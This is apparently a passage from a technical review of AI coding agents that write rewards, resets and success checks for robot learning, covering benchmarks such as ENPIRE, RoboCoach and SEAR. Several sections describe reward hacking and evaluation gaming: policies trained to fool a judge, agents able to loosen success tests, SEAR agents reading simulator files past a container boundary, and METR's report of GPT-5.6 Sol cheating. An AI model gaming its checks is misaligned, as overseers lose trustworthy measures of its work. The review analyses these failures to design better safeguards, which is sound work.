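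All the robots in FailBench are arms at tables, so the figures may not apply to walking robots. The benchmark also covers only whether a task succeeded, while RDA and ROOT need a judge to assess how the robot moved. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025.

Judges can also reject good behaviour. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024), an early study of video-language models as critics of robots, warned that these models may object to events that never happened. An agent that keeps revising in response to such objections has no clear stopping point.

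### What a 77% judge lets through

The consequences of 77% accuracy depend on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 200 of 1,000 episodes. The judge passes 154 of the 200 successes and 184 of the 800 failures, so 54% of the 338 episodes it passes are failures.

| True success rate | Success rate according to the judge | Failures among passed episodes |
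|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 85% |
| 20% | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 66% | 7% |

The judge is least reliable early in a search, when most attempts fail and the agents most need to know which reward has begun to work. A bias towards judging episodes successful makes this worse. A judge that recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures also has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If only 20% of episodes succeed, about 62% of those it passes are failures.

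Adding more judges helps only a little, because the models often misjudge the same attempts. A majority vote of the three best FailBench models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone in the same test. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would score about 0.83. Asking one model four times, as Lee and colleagues did, mainly removes random variation in its answers and doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

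### Why training against a judge makes its errors more common

The discussion so far assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on the judge. When the judge's scores are used as rewards, training pushes the robot towards behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. They trained an existing policy further using Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of task progress.

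| Training signal | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's measure | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

The wrong-drawer columns count only attempts that failed to open the middle drawer. Training with Robometer nearly tripled these failures on the real robot, even though it looked successful by success rate alone. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect in simulation.

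This happened even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than opening the wrong drawer. In the starting policy's attempts, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall. Most other failures scored low because the robot achieved almost nothing. Training moves the policy away from low-scoring behaviour and towards both kinds of drawer-opening, which score well above average.

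Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for training that maximises a score r but also penalises departures from the starting policy. The best policy under this rule gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, a type of behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. For a rough calculation, give every attempt the average score for its type and set 1/β to 2. Successes then rise from 17% to 30%, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

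Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. If the wrong behaviour gets the highest scores, training eventually replaces successes with it, as happened in some of their other drawer experiments.

Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was an attempt that had opened the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, barely better than guessing. The usual test of a reward model would have missed this problem because it uses random pairs, and the easy failures among them raised the overall figure.

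RDA and ROOT apply less pressure than this, because their policies train on reward code and the judge only helps to choose and revise it. But choosing the best of many candidates also favours those the judge overrates. If all eight of RDA's rewards in a round produce bad policies, and each policy has an independent 23% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.77⁸, or 88%. RDA's reward writer also reads the judge's explanations, so it could learn to write rewards that satisfy the judge but not the user.

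### Giving the judge better evidence

*No Free Checker* (Wan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways of verifying what robot policies do. According to Li and colleagues' survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, it found a trade-off between how available a judgement is and how credible it is. A vision-language model can judge almost any video, whereas a precise measurement is more credible but someone has to build it for each task. Designers therefore have to decide which evidence to add to the video.

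Several camera views help when an object or the robot's body hides the outcome. They don't help a model that can see the right area but misreads it. ROOT's judges had three views and still gave high ratings to inaccurate trots. Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome can help a little. In FailBench, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 wrong answers but making 160 correct ones wrong.

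Judges can also train on a policy's own successes and failures. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach a model the small visual differences that general models miss. They then used it to choose between possible actions, which improved average success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. Such a judge may not work as well elsewhere. In FailBench, all five specialised detectors that could be compared with their base models did worse than those models.

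In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate videos of robots, and found that some videos scored well because blur hid their faults or because they showed little movement. Their judge first describes the video without knowing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what it expects to see. RDA's judge, by contrast, reads the instruction and the reward code first. A separate step in Li and Lin's system lists the task's requirements, and a video of a failed task earns zero however good it looks. Without that rule, a flawless-looking video of a failure would earn 0.30 out of 1. The researchers developed the system on 180 videos and note that results on those videos don't show how well it works on new ones.

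Simulator state is the strongest addition when it is available. It can show whether both hands are touching the box, how hard they press and whether the plug is within 5 mm of its final position. But these checks cover only what someone thought to measure, so the video remains useful for noticing the unexpected. Luo and colleagues also used simulator state without writing a new success test. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward. Wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16% in simulation and 11% on the real robot, while success rose about as much as with the simulator's own measure.

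Real robots have no simulator state to consult, which is why ENPIRE's agents build checks from camera images. People can still watch a sample of the videos. If 10% of the episodes a judge passes are really failures, a person who checks 29 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking some rejected episodes as well gives both of the judge's error rates, which makes it possible to correct its estimate:

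true success rate = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For the 77% judge, this gives (0.338 − 0.23) / (0.77 − 0.23), or 20%. The correction works only for the policy whose videos the person checked, because further training can change which mistakes are common.

Luo and colleagues also suggest checking the reward before training starts by running the starting policy, labelling the results, and looking for a type of failure that scores higher than the behaviour it could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, although they made two of those predictions after training.

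Human checking would take little time for a system like RDA. A humanoid search runs five rounds of eight policies with three rollouts each, which produces 120 videos. Only 15 of them show the winning policies, so a person could watch each round's winner before the next round builds on it.

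## ENPIRE: agents that write rewards and resets for real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, has coding agents write programs that reset a real robot's task after each attempt and decide whether the attempt worked. A person usually has to do this for a real robot, whereas a simulator can put a cube back on the table instantly and report its exact position.

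In ENPIRE's first phase, agents write safety limits, a reset routine and a success check for one task, with feedback from people. In the second phase, these stay fixed while agents try to raise the success rate by changing how the robot learns. The tasks are pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and fastening and cutting a cable tie.

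### Resets that start at the hard part

The safety limits restrict where the arms may go and how they may move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset. The gripper also limits its own force, so the robot stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something.

To write a reset, an agent combines tools that people supply. One outlines any object named in words, another tracks an object's position and orientation, and a third plans arm movements that avoid collisions. The torque in the gripper's motor provides a rough sense of touch and shows when an object is slipping. For the graphics card, the reset routine finds the motherboard and slot in the camera images, grips the card, uses the torque to check the grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a waiting position.

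For tasks that depend on precise contact, the reset puts the robot right before the hardest step instead of at the start of the whole task. In the pin task, the reset routine picks up a pin, turns it to a good angle and holds it over the hole, so the policy practises only the insertion.

Starting at the hard stage of a task saves a lot of robot time. In Li and colleagues' benchmark of coding agents on simulated robots, unlimited resets and saved states raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 28% to 53%. In about two thirds of the successes, the agent had started from a saved state, which let it retry a hard stage without repeating the rest.

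But the success rate then covers only the part after the reset. If, for example, the reset routine picks up a pin correctly 90% of the time and the policy inserts 99% of those pins, the robot completes the whole job about 89% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that resetting only to convenient states leaves out the states that most need testing. According to NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page, the resets vary the starting state and software records whether each reset worked. That helps, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the resets succeed.

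The project page shows automatic resets for Push-T, the pins, the graphics card and fastening the cable tie, but not for cutting the tie, because a cut can't be undone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, points out that a system like this can take on only tasks that software can evaluate and reset.

### The pin check and the cable-tie check

To create a success check, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for speed, precision (the share of passed attempts that really succeeded) and recall (the share of successes that pass). An agent then writes code that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and revises it to match the recordings as accurately and quickly as possible.

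For the pins, the request was to give 1 only if the pin is fully inserted and held in place. The agent's check combines three signals:

- The camera images show whether the tip of the pin lines up with the hole.
- The height of the gripper shows how deep the pin has gone.
- The estimated force on the gripper shows whether the pin is in contact with something.

Each signal covers a weakness in another. A pin hovering above the hole can look aligned from overhead, but the gripper is too high. A pin pressed against the surface beside the hole produces force, but it is out of line and the gripper is again too high. It would be harder to detect a failure in which the pin hits the rim and slides up between the gripper's fingers. The gripper could then get low enough and register some force with the pin still outside the hole, so the check would depend on how well the cameras see the tip.

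For the cable tie, the check must detect whether the strap passes through the head. From one angle, a strap lying across the head can look as if it goes through, so the agent used one camera above and another on the right. The code crops each image, outlines the strap and the head, and tests whether the strap extends through the head by more than a set length. It then combines the two results into one reward. The agent also tried different wordings for the outlining tool, adjusted the depth thresholds to remove background clutter, and sped up the code until it ran in under 150 milliseconds.

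Suppose each camera wrongly passes 10% of failures and correctly passes 95% of successes, and the code requires both cameras to pass an attempt. If their errors are independent, adding the second camera reduces the share of failures passed from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of successes missed from 5% to about 10%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a gripper that hides the strap from one camera may partly hide it from the other.

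### How accurate the checks are

Xiao and colleagues give no measured precision, recall or false-positive rate for either check. Their appendix on reward design describes how they tested the cable-tie check, but not how well it performed. They set aside a few minutes of labelled snapshots that the agent could not train on, and did not let the agent change how the score was computed.

However, the agent could study the mistakes on those snapshots and revise the check. After several revisions, a good score partly reflects tuning to those snapshots, so it is no longer an independent estimate of accuracy. Snapshots taken moments apart also look much alike, so a few minutes of them provide less evidence than the same number of more varied snapshots would.

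The bigger problem is that the recordings are made before training, so they may not show the failures that become common during training against the check. Luo and colleagues found an extreme case with Robometer, a model that estimates the chance of success. Its published recipe ends an episode when that estimate exceeds 0.6. On their drawer task, this test passed 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the real successes.

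A better test would have people label new attempts by the trained policy. If the check rejected 100 out of 100 new failures, its false-positive rate on such failures would very likely be below 3%. Collecting 100 failures from a policy that rarely fails takes a long time, but some could come from earlier versions of the policy.

### Why the checks stay fixed, and whether anything enforces it

An agent that could edit the cable-tie check could raise its score just by reducing how much strap must come through the head. If the check can't change, a higher score has to come from different behaviour or from luck. A fixed check also makes results comparable across agents and hours.

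Xiao and colleagues call the finished tools "immutable", but they describe no mechanism that enforces this. Each agent works in a sandbox limited to one code repository. There it can run commands without asking permission, use the internet freely and read all the robot data from the current session. A local server relays its commands to the robot. They don't say whether the success check runs on that server, out of the agent's reach, or is in the repository, where the agent may be able to edit it. They report no tampering.

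ENPIRE's tests in the household simulator RoboCasa had stricter rules. The researchers removed functions that revealed hidden information or let a program reset the scene, and they scored the results with the simulator's own success test.

Other papers describe physical trials more explicitly. *EndoRSI* (2026) improves policies for an endoscope robot. People decide whether each trial succeeded, and the coding agent has no live connection to the camera or motors during the trial. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026), the control program measures the agents' work instead of leaving the agents to measure it themselves.

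*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that improve robots, puts the grading code and the test scenes in a separate container. Some agents still found ways around the separation, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

Locking the check also doesn't fix faults already in it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) points out that a change may exploit the same evaluator that selects it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RESET*, where a robot had to place a carton upright on a box. When the criterion was only "carton on box", a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%. When they instead took the criterion from the final state of a successful demonstration, it required the carton to stand upright, and the same program scored 0%.

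*No Free Checker* (2026) proposes finding such faults by scoring the same rollouts twice, first with the check used in training and then with checks that were not. For the cable tie, a new check could be a third camera or a person who tugs the strap. If the success rate is much lower on the new check, the policy has probably learned to pass the training check without doing the task.

### Searching for a training method

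In the second phase, each agent receives a goal. For the pins, the goal is 50 successful episodes in a row. The agent reads research papers, proposes a change, edits the training code, runs the robot and studies the logs and videos. It may train the policy to imitate human demonstrations (behaviour cloning), use reinforcement learning, combine the two or write a control program itself. People supplied the basic training code, including a pipeline for reinforcement learning on real robots.

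The project page shows 86 ideas from one pin-insertion run. Of the labelled ideas, adding a term that keeps the reinforcement-learning policy close to the demonstrations helped most, raising the score by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into the training data added 3.8 points, compensating for controller error added 1.3, and halving the batch size added 0.9.

The score in these figures is the average across the team of each agent's best success rate so far, so a lucky test can raise it but an unlucky one can't lower it. Another chart on the page labels a rise of 12.5 points "Re-evaluate", and that rise is larger than the gain from any of the ideas. In a team of eight, one agent going from 0% to 100% would cause a rise of that size, so it may reflect a late first measurement. The label still suggests that the agents retested something instead of improving it.

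The agents also wrote a summary of what they had learned from the pin task. Xiao and colleagues report that agents given this summary reached a high success rate at inserting the graphics card, a similar task.

### What the 99% success rate counts

ENPIRE's main result is a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a cable tie. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries, a measure NVIDIA calls "pass@8".

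The robot sees the result of one try before starting the next, so the tries are not independent. If they were, a policy that succeeded in 44% of single tries would succeed within eight tries about 99% of the time (1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99). Xiao and colleagues count retries deliberately, arguing that recovering from mistakes matters in precise work. That seems fair for a pin that can be moved back over the hole, but much less so when one failed try ruins the part. Reporting the first-try success rate as well would cover both cases.

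Retries also give a faulty check more chances to pass a failure. Suppose the rollout ends as soon as the check reports success, and the check wrongly passes 5% of failed tries. A robot that never inserts a pin would then score

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would still score about 8%.

The generated checks, not people, decided which attempts counted as successes. The paper reports no human rescoring of the final policies and doesn't say how many rollouts the 99% is based on. The pin task's target of 50 successes in a row is more informative, because a policy with a true success rate of 94% would reach it only about one time in 20. But agents that test many policies over long runs have many chances to reach it by luck, and reaching it would not reveal errors in the check.

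SEAR uses a stricter test on similar two-armed robots. For most tasks, practice ends after ten successes in a row or 12 hours. The final program then runs once on each of ten new scenes arranged by a person, who also confirms each verdict. Programs succeeded more often in practice than on the new scenes. Wang and colleagues describe ENPIRE's evidence of generalisation as only "qualitative".

### Eight robots with one agent each

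The fleet has eight identical stations. Each has two six-jointed arms, at least three cameras, a workstation with one graphics processor, and its own coding agent. No central agent assigns the work. The agents share code and results through Git, a version-control system that lets each agent work on its own branch, look at the others' branches and copy changes that worked.

The table shows the time needed to reach the target on two tasks. Robot time is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of stations.

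| Task and target | One agent | Eight agents | Robot time, one agent | Robot time, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, full normalised score | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion, near-perfect success | Over 90 minutes | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

Eight stations therefore finish a little over twice as fast but use roughly three times as much robot time. This may be worthwhile for a laboratory that already owns the robots, but it is a weak reason to buy seven more.

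The robots are idle for much of that time while their agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model to respond. As the fleet grows, the robots spend a smaller share of their time running experiments, because the agents spend longer summarising each other's branches. Token use per minute grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rises sharply at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a successful policy also grows much faster than the time needed to reach one falls.

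The results don't show how much of the speed comes from sharing. Eight agents working alone would also tend to find a good method sooner than one, because they have more chances to find it. A fair comparison would run eight isolated agents for the same time, but Wang and colleagues found no such control in their review of ENPIRE.

In their own simulation experiments, two of the five models did slightly better on the hardest set of tasks with three short, separate attempts than with one long session of the same total length. The other three did 5 to 24 points worse with the short attempts, mainly because those attempts ended before the models had succeeded once.

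### Push-T in simulation and on the real robot

Push-T gives the clearest comparison between simulation and the real robot. Three agents, Codex (running on GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6), had to write a control program that pushes a block to a target position and angle. In simulation, all three reached a 95% success rate, Codex and Claude Code within about two hours and Kimi Code in about twice that time, but two of the three failed on the real robot.

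All three agents passed in simulation, but only one succeeded on the real robot. Three agents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but HARBOR's box-lifting policies showed a similar gap, with 100% success in one simulator and two successes in ten real trials.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and block movements that vary between trials and between robots. The block is probably also harder to see, because the real arm can hide it from the overhead camera. The software therefore has one command that moves the arm out of view and another that brings it back.

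Codex wrote code for an easier version of the real task, with a looser tolerance. It got its first success after 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, 72 minutes when it could not see them at all, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate vision model about them. The agent could apparently work out a good deal from the logs, and repeated questions to the vision model slowed it down.

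### Programs that fit their simulator too well

In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (August 2026), Xie, Chen and Goldberg asked Claude Code with the model Fable 5 to solve the same simulated task, Push-T, without a learned policy. The agent found the simulator online, experimented in it to learn how the block responds to pushes, and wrote a controller that repeatedly chooses a side, approaches, pushes and backs away. The controller succeeded from all 200 test positions, compared with 62.5% for a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations. The study did not include a real robot.

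Xie and colleagues warn that coding agents tend to treat a simulator as a complete and authoritative specification of the task. An agent's program may then rely on details that are missing or different in reality, such as exact state variables, how the simulator draws objects, or regularities in its contact physics. They recommend treating the simulator as a hypothesis about the real system.

A likely example is in their own controller, where the version that uses camera images finds the block by matching pixels to the simulator's fixed set of colours. This works well when every block has exactly the same shade, but shadows, reflections or a different lamp could easily break it. Relying on those colours was fair because the task was to succeed in the simulator, but the resulting 97.2% success rate is weak evidence that the program could find a real block. Another part of the controller may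 transfer better because it adjusts its estimate of friction after each push.

The agent also extended the task to all 26 letters of the alphabet. Over three rounds of revision, its success rate rose from 47.1% to 99.4%, partly because it read the simulator's source code to learn why some letters failed. In this benchmark, which the agent also wrote, a letter has to cover only 90% of its target, compared with 95% in the original Push-T test, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

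Changing the robot affected the success rate even in simulation. With camera images as input, the letter controller succeeded 99.2% of the time in the flat simulator, 98.5% with a simulated UR5e arm, and 89.8% with a simulated Franka arm, though the arm tests also varied the target position.

Agents can also exploit bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers eventually used a fault in the simulated physics to surf on boxes and get past the hiders' forts.

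Researchers can check for some of these exploits. *RoboARC* (2026), a set of simulated puzzles for robot arms, replayed 250 successful puzzle attempts by coding agents and measured how far objects sank into each other, a common error in simulated contact. The deepest overlap in an attempt was typically 0.29 mm and never more than 2.13 mm, close to the 0.22 mm and 2.18 mm in the benchmark's own solutions. So the agents do not seem to have solved the puzzles by forcing parts through each other. A program that depended on the simulator's colours would still pass this test, so each kind of simulator quirk needs its own check.

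### Testing whether a simulated pass predicts a real one

Sun and colleagues built RESET partly to avoid the hours of robot time and the custom reset equipment that they say ENPIRE needs for each task. RESET reconstructs a simulated scene from one successful run on a real robot. Agents then practise in the simulation, and only the finished program runs on hardware. Across four robots, these programs succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials (80%).

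On two of the robots, the researchers also recreated the layout of every real trial in simulation and ran the same program again. On the robot that had supplied the original recordings, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials. But this robot succeeded in 73 of the trials, so a simulator that always predicted success would have matched 91% of them. The other robot is a better test because it succeeded in only 61 of 80 trials (76%). The simulation matched 90% of its outcomes.

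However, the simulation has to be accurate in the details that matter to the task. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately set the simulated table 2 cm too low. The first cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height for that table and succeeded 98% of the time, so practice gave the agent almost nothing to fix. In three runs, the final program succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time with the table at its correct height, compared with 96% for a program that had practised at that height.

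On four tasks, programs for a Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded 84% of the time in simulation but in only 13 of 40 real trials. They did worse on the real robot because its base shifted whenever the arms moved, while the simulation held the lower body still.

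## EmboCoach-Bench: agents that edit the whole training program

ENPIRE's agents could change almost everything about how a robot learned, but worked on only a few physical tasks. EmboCoach-Bench, a benchmark from January 2026, gives coding agents similar freedom on 32 simulated tasks. Depending on the task, an agent may rewrite the reward, the neural network, the handling of training data or the learning algorithm. The agent's score is the success rate of the policy it produces.

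RoboCoach appears to be a later version of the same project. It has the same number of tasks and the same loop of drafting, debugging and improving code, but it renames the benchmark RoboCoach-Bench and uses the name RoboCoach for the agent system that works through the tasks. It describes the method and results more fully, though its numbers may differ slightly from those in the January version.

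### What an agent may edit

The simulated tasks come from four collections: ManiSkill, Meta-World, RoboTwin and Robomimic. The robot learns by reinforcement learning in 25 tasks and by imitating recorded demonstrations in the other seven. The agent starts from working code that comes with the simulator in 21 tasks, and from templates with the main logic missing in the other 11.

Each agent gets a terminal, a file editor and a written specification. The specification sets the goal and the computing budget, lists the files the agent may change, and includes some advice about the task.

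In one task, a robot has to push a cube to a target area. The agent must write one function that returns the reward at each step and another that scales this reward to between 0 and 1. It may edit only two files, the task's code and the PPO training script. An existing function, `evaluate`, tests for success by checking that the cube is within a set distance of the target and still on the table.

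### Drafting, debugging and improving

One round of RoboCoach works like this:

1. A coding agent edits a separate copy of the code.
2. It runs a short test of ten episodes, which catches crashes before a long training job begins.
3. The full training job runs, and the agent can look up the reward curve and success rate.
4. A vision-language model watches videos of the trained policy and describes problems, such as a jerky approach that knocks the object aside.
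5. A second agent reads all the results and recommends the next edit. It also decides whether to continue from this version, go back to the best one so far or start again from the original code.

RoboCoach keeps every version in a tree, as RF-Agent and ROOT do. On four RoboTwin tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, the full system averaged 61%, compared with 47% for a single attempt without feedback and 49% for the human-written reference code. Removing text feedback such as error messages cut the average to 50%, and removing the choice of which version to continue from cut it to 52%. Removing video cut it to 56% and removing training measurements cut it to 57%, but these two drops are small enough to be due to chance.

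### What the 26.5% gain measures

EmboCoach-Bench claims in its abstract that agents beat human-engineered baselines by 26.5% in average success rate. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points, but the later results suggest percentage points. The table compares the reference code's 60.2% average with the agents' scores averaged in three ways, and also gives the average for single attempts.

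| Agents' score | Average | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each task | 87.6% | +27.4 | +45% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.2% | +20.0 | +33% |
| Average of all seven models | 73.0% | +12.8 | +21% |
| All seven models, single attempt | 39.1% | −21.1 | −35% |

The January figure is closest to the 27.4 points in the top row. If the researchers calculated it that way, a user would get this gain only by picking the right model for each task in advance. Choosing the best model after seeing the scores also inflates the average, as it does when Eureka picks a reward. The second row is a better guide for someone using one model.

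The gain also depends heavily on how good the reference code is. The reference code succeeded 0% of the time at inserting a peg from the side, 12% at standing a peg upright and 15% at pulling a coffee mug. These three tasks and a second version of the upright-peg task account for 40% of the total gain in the top row. On seven other tasks the reference code already scored 100%, so the agents could not improve the score. The comparison therefore shows that agents can improve the code that comes with a simulator, but it doesn't show that they beat an engineer who spends the same time tuning it.

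Some scores are also less precise than they look. The evaluation protocol specifies 100 test episodes per task, but every ManiSkill score for the agents is a rounded multiple of 1/16 (0.06, 0.31, 0.62, 0.94 and so on), which suggests that those tests had only 16 episodes. If so, a policy that succeeds in all 16 could still have a true success rate as low as about 83%. The agents' worst result against the reference, 62% compared with 73% at pushing a T-shaped block, could also easily be due to chance.

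### A recovery from 6% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.5's first program for picking up a cube in ManiSkill ran without crashing, but the policy it trained succeeded 6% of the time, probably once in 16 episodes. After the improvement loop, the success rate was 100%, compared with 92% for the reference code.

Training curves and video can expose this fault, for example by showing a gripper that hovers beside the cube to collect intermediate rewards. Error messages alone could not have exposed it, because the code already ran.

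The model did not recover reliably, however. When it had to fill in the missing logic for the same task from a template, its first program crashed and its final policy reached only 12%. The other six models all reached 100% on that version.

The researchers published a detailed log of edits from a different run, in which an agent improved a two-armed robot's imitation of demonstrations. In the first round, the agent enlarged the network, lengthened the planned sequence of movements from eight steps to 16, and added random changes to the training images. Some of its later edits fixed problems it had caused itself. In the next round, it stopped the random changes from also affecting the validation data, and later it fixed a component from the first round that the program created too late to reload from a saved checkpoint.

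One likely mistake stayed in the code. The agent smoothed the demonstrated movements using this rule:

smoothed action = 0.1 × current action + 0.9 × previous smoothed action

With these weights, a sudden command to close the gripper is only 57% complete eight steps later, so the policy learns to imitate movements that lag well behind the demonstrations. Light smoothing would use roughly the opposite weights. The log lists edits but no success rates for each round, so it is unclear how much this mistake affected them.

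### RoboCoach on real robots

On four real-robot tasks, RoboCoach's policies succeeded 68% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the human-designed references. Both sets of policies came from training π₀.₅, an existing model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The table converts the published rates into numbers of successes.

| Task | Reference | RoboCoach | Trials for each |
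|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Stack a cube | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Put a container on a plate | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 15 | 18 | 18 |

RoboCoach had ten more successes in 56 trials. No single task gives convincing evidence of an improvement, and the combined difference is near the limit of what chance could explain. The trials also don't show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the policies.

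The two sides had matched computing budgets, but RoboCoach also saw videos from the real robot while tuning the training settings, and it kept the best checkpoint. Some of its lead may come from trying several versions on the robot. The experiment provides no direct evidence about reward design, because the agents were tuning how a model learned from demonstrations.

### When an agent can change its own score

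An agent that is allowed to edit the whole training program can raise its score without improving the robot. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the return ten times larger, which is one reason to judge policies by success rate instead. Adding the test scenes to the training data raises the success rate on those scenes but not on others. Most directly, the agent can change the success test itself, whereas a policy that games its reward or an agent that exploits a flaw in a fixed test leaves the measure unchanged.

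In the cube-pushing task, the success test appears to be in the same file as the reward functions that the agent has to write, so an agent could loosen the test as easily as it edits the reward. The specification forbids changes to the metric, but RoboCoach's evaluation protocol does not describe how the researchers enforce this rule.

Banning every edit to evaluation code would also cause problems, because some of that code contains bugs. In the published log, the agent was right to turn off random image changes during validation. It would be safer to let agents fix the checks they use during development but keep the final test out of their reach. Xiao and colleagues set up automatic resets and verification before ENPIRE's agents began improving policies, although they don't describe locking that code either.

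SEAR, the benchmark of agents that improve robots, evaluates policies more strictly. Wang and colleagues divide the starting states for each randomised task into three sets. Agents can practise freely on the first set. A separate judge scores policies on the second set during development and reports the results to the agents. It uses the third set only once, to score the finished policy. The judge ignores any success that the policy reports.

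### What agents have actually done

One problem observed in robot work is that the SEAR agents used the simulator's files. This gave them an unfair advantage, but it is not the same as rewriting the test.

Agents can also mislead themselves without cheating. In one SEAR experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to practise without a judge, so it wrote its own test for whether an object was in the right place. It calibrated the test on 16 episodes, only three of which were failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The test later reported success in 699 rollouts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The test also determined when the robot stopped, so 637 rollouts ended without another attempt to grasp the object.

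The agent recorded the test's mistaken result in its notes as fact, and every later session relied on it. That run's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Because an agent can be this wrong about its own work by accident, an independent test is necessary even when nobody suspects cheating.

The strongest evidence of deliberate-looking cheating comes from software tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

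The risk of cheating that METR found probably carries over to simulated robot tasks, because they are also software and their success test is often just another file. It carries over less directly to real robots when a person sets up the scene and checks the result. METR's result does not show how often agents cheat when they train robots.

### Learning or just trying more often

A rising success rate also doesn't prove that an agent has learned from experience. Wang and colleagues list five other explanations and pair each with a control:

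| Other explanation | Control in SEAR |
|---|---|
| The agent had more attempts | Compare one long session with the best of three separate sessions, each a third as long |
| The test was familiar | Use starting states and tasks that the agent has not seen |
| The agent had hidden information | Give the finished policy to a separate judge |
| The agent was lucky | Repeat the whole run three times |
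| The agent had a larger budget | Give every method the same development time |

Independent restarts matter because repeated attempts help even when an agent learns nothing. If a short session has a 30% chance of producing a working program, three independent sessions have a 66% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.7³). A long session has to succeed more than 66% of the time before we can conclude that staying with the same program helped.

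By this standard, RoboCoach's rise from 39% to 73% is hard to interpret. The lower figure comes from a single attempt and the higher one from a loop of repeated attempts, so the gain could come from feedback, from the extra attempts, or from both. The tests that remove particular kinds of feedback are more useful, but they cover only four tasks and one model.

In SEAR, a long session helped most on tasks with a hidden hardware fault, such as a miscalibrated arm. Opus 5 typically needed 28 minutes for its first success on these tasks, so a one-hour session beat the best of three 20-minute sessions by 66 points.

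Saved code and notes can raise or lower an agent's success rate. On RoboLab, SEAR's hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of episodes when it started each task without them. Using its own library from earlier tasks lowered this to 42.4%, but using a library written by Opus 5 raised it to 60.6%. Repeating whole runs is also important, because two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash with the same setup differed by 20.9 points.

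Success rates also fell as the tests differed more from what the agents had practised. Opus 5's programs averaged 87.8% from new starting states of the practised tasks and 59.7% when the scene or hardware changed. When the agent practised without instructions and then wrote programs for new tasks, its programs averaged 33.3% in the same simulator and 28.7% in a different one. So new starting states are a fairly easy test, and a high score on them doesn't show that a skill will transfer to another task.

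Wang and colleagues compared SEAR with five earlier systems, including ENPIRE and RATs. None of the five had published results for both equal-budget restarts and a run without saved experience. RATs had the broadest generalisation tests, covering changed scenes, new tasks and a new simulator, while another system, Waddle, had no reported generalisation test. They chose criteria that suit their own benchmark, but the two controls address real gaps in the evidence, because without them a system that only makes more attempts can appear to learn better.

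### Hyperagents: changing the way an agent improves

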